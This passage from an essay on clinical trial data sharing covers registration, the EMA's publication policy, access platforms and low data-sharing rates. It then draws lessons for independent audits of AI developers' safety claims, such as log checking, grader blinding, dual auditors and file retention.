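The difference on cancer was more important to patients. Both teams found roughly twice the risk at 48 months, with intervals wide enough to include no increase. Only Oregon reported the 24-month result, a statistically significant increase in risk, and it urged caution because the cancers were of different kinds. Someone who read only York's report would have learned just that the evidence on cancer was inconclusive. Low and colleagues, who include a member of each team, describe the results as broadly similar and the importance of the differences as debatable.

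### Registration, publication and access

Since 2005, leading medical journals have required investigators to publicly register a trial before enrolling the first patient. The entry lists the main outcome and the planned number of patients. Readers can then check whether the outcomes in an article differ from those registered, as they did for Study 329, and look for unpublished trials. A US law passed in 2007 also requires the sponsors of many trials to post summary results, but *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* describes compliance as inconsistent and says that officials have done little to enforce the law.

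The EMA announced in 2010 that it intended to publish study reports after deciding whether to approve a drug. *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* (Eichler, Abadie and colleagues, 2012) was European regulators' response to the demands of Doshi and colleagues. The regulators accepted that secrecy could not continue, but wanted to protect patients' privacy and guard against poor reanalyses. The EMA adopted its publication policy in 2014. Companies propose redactions to their reports, and the agency decides whether to accept them. The agency suspended most publication between 2018 and 2023, around the time of its move from London to Amsterdam. It has published study reports under the policy, but not participant data.

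Researchers who want participant data usually apply to a data access committee, which reviews their analysis plan and approves or rejects the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that gives them access for a fixed period, such as 12 months. They normally work on a secure platform, where they can analyse the files but export only their code and summary results. GSK's portal, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, grew to cover more than 1,500 studies.

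In *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data*, Wallach, Krumholz and Ross (2021) describe how this arrangement hampered their work on rosiglitazone. After their 2020 paper appeared, readers asked whether they had missed some deaths. They could not rerun the analysis because their access had ended around the time they submitted the paper, and GSK had moved the data to another platform. When they rechecked their counts, they found they had undercounted deaths in four trials. For ADOPT, they think the shared files lacked a complete list of deaths, which can happen when a company removes information that might identify patients. The files for the other three trials included no such list. Some of the cardiovascular deaths that seemed to be missing from the participant data in 2020 may therefore have seemed missing because the shared files were incomplete. Wallach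 and colleagues recommend keeping the original files and code available to researchers for a reasonable period, such as five years after publication.

### How often promised data arrive

Many researchers never reach a data-sharing platform. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* cites a 2022 study by Gabelica and colleagues, who asked for the data behind 1,792 articles that had offered it on reasonable request. The table compares their result with those of three other studies.

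| Study | Sample | Data found or received |
|---|---|---|
| Gabelica and colleagues | 1,792 articles that offered data on request | 123 (6.9%) |
| Danchev and colleagues | 334 trials that declared data sharing | 2 on a journal's website (0.6%) |
| Surgical trials | 130 trials, most with no sharing statement | 4 (3.1%) |
| Cancer research | 29 articles in journals that require sharing | 14 (48%) |

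Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, looked at trials published in three leading medical journals. They found data for two of the trials on the journals' websites. In 89 of the articles, the trial researchers said the data would be in a repository, and Danchev and colleagues found the data for 17 of them.

Leading journals require a statement about data sharing, but they do not require authors to share their data. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* found that two of 65 trials shared data in each period, before and after this policy. Five of the trials offered data on request, but none of those five teams replied. Naudet argues in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* that the policy is inadequate and needs rigorous enforcement.

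Stricter journal rules seem to lead to more data sharing. *How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available* found that the odds of authors sharing data were nearly ten times as high in journals that required it as in journals with no policy. Journals that only encouraged sharing had about the same results as those that had no policy. Only 29 articles came under the strictest rules, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and more than half of those articles still did not comply.

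### What carries over to AI audits

An AI developer's nearest equivalent to registering a trial is to freeze its forecasts before checking the results, as OpenAI did with its forecasts of GPT-5.4's behavior. Trial registration works partly because a trial is hard to hide from the hospitals, ethics committees and patients involved. A developer can run its test privately before registering it, so an AI registry would also need random seeds that nobody knows until after registration.

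Like individual participant data, a sampler log lets an outsider recount the events, but the recount can only be as complete as the files. Study 329's listings omitted about one in seven of the adverse events on the paroxetine patients' forms that the team checked, and the ADOPT files were probably missing deaths. An AI auditor likewise needs a second record, such as network logs, to check the sampler log against. Unlike a trial auditor, who can't repeat a patient's eight weeks in the trial, an AI auditor may also be able to replay an output.

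Grading errors can distort a low-probability claim more than coding errors distort a trial, because a trial compares groups. If a coder misses half the events in both groups, the ratio of their event rates stays the same. A claim about a model's absolute rate has no comparison group to cancel out the error. If the 2015 count for Study 329 is right, the 2001 article included only five of the 11 affected patients on paroxetine. A grader that missed as large a share of harmful outputs would more than double the number of consecutive outputs that must be graded harmless to support the developer's claim.

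Auditors can take the same precaution as Le Noury and colleagues by hiding from graders which model or company produced each output. They should also read examples from every category, including the mild ones, because a label such as "ambiguous request" could conceal dangerous answers, as "emotional lability" concealed suicide attempts.

Data platforms and secure enclaves both let outsiders analyse files they cannot take away, but a platform shows researchers the records. Because Le Noury and colleagues could read the forms, they found events that the company had failed to transcribe. An auditor who receives only a count from an enclave cannot check for such errors, so the audit agreement should let the auditor read a sample of outputs. Expired access would also be a more serious problem than on a platform if the enclave erases the weights and prompts after each run. The developer and the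 auditor should therefore have to keep their files for several years, so that they can rerun the test if someone later questions the result.

The York and Oregon results also support having two auditors analyse the same log separately. Even if the auditors agree on how to define the event, they may differ on other choices, such as how to group the prompts. An independent body, not the developer, could rule on redactions, as the EMA does.

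The figures on data sharing suggest that auditors should give little weight to a developer's offer to provide evidence "on request". A regulator or customer could treat a low-probability claim as unsupported until the auditor has the files. If they set that condition before release, the developer would have a reason to supply the files promptly.

### Where the comparison fails

Developers can collect far more data than drug companies can. Even if none of the 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone had suffered a heart attack, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate would have been about one in 5,200. Researchers were still arguing about the drug's effect on heart attacks 13 years after Nissen and Wolski's analysis, partly because large new trials are slow and expensive. A developer can often settle a dispute about an old test by running a new one, if it has kept the model's weights. It cannot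 do this for incidents that depended on a particular user or on an outside system that has since changed.

Models also change much faster than drugs. Rosiglitazone is the same molecule it was in 1999, so an analysis from 2020 still applies to it. The reanalysis of Study 329 came 14 years after the original article. Even with the company's cooperation, the Medtronic teams published their findings about 18 months after receiving the data. A developer might replace its model several times in that period. Auditors therefore need to agree on definitions, software and terms of access before a release, and to check whether evidence about one version applies to the next.

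Drug regulators have legal powers that most AI auditors lack. A company that refuses to give the FDA its trial data cannot get a drug approved, and the FDA had the RECORD trial of rosiglitazone rechecked years after approving the drug. But regulators don't always use their powers. Doshi and colleagues learned that Roche had never given the EMA full study reports for at least 15 oseltamivir trials, apparently because the agency had not asked for them.
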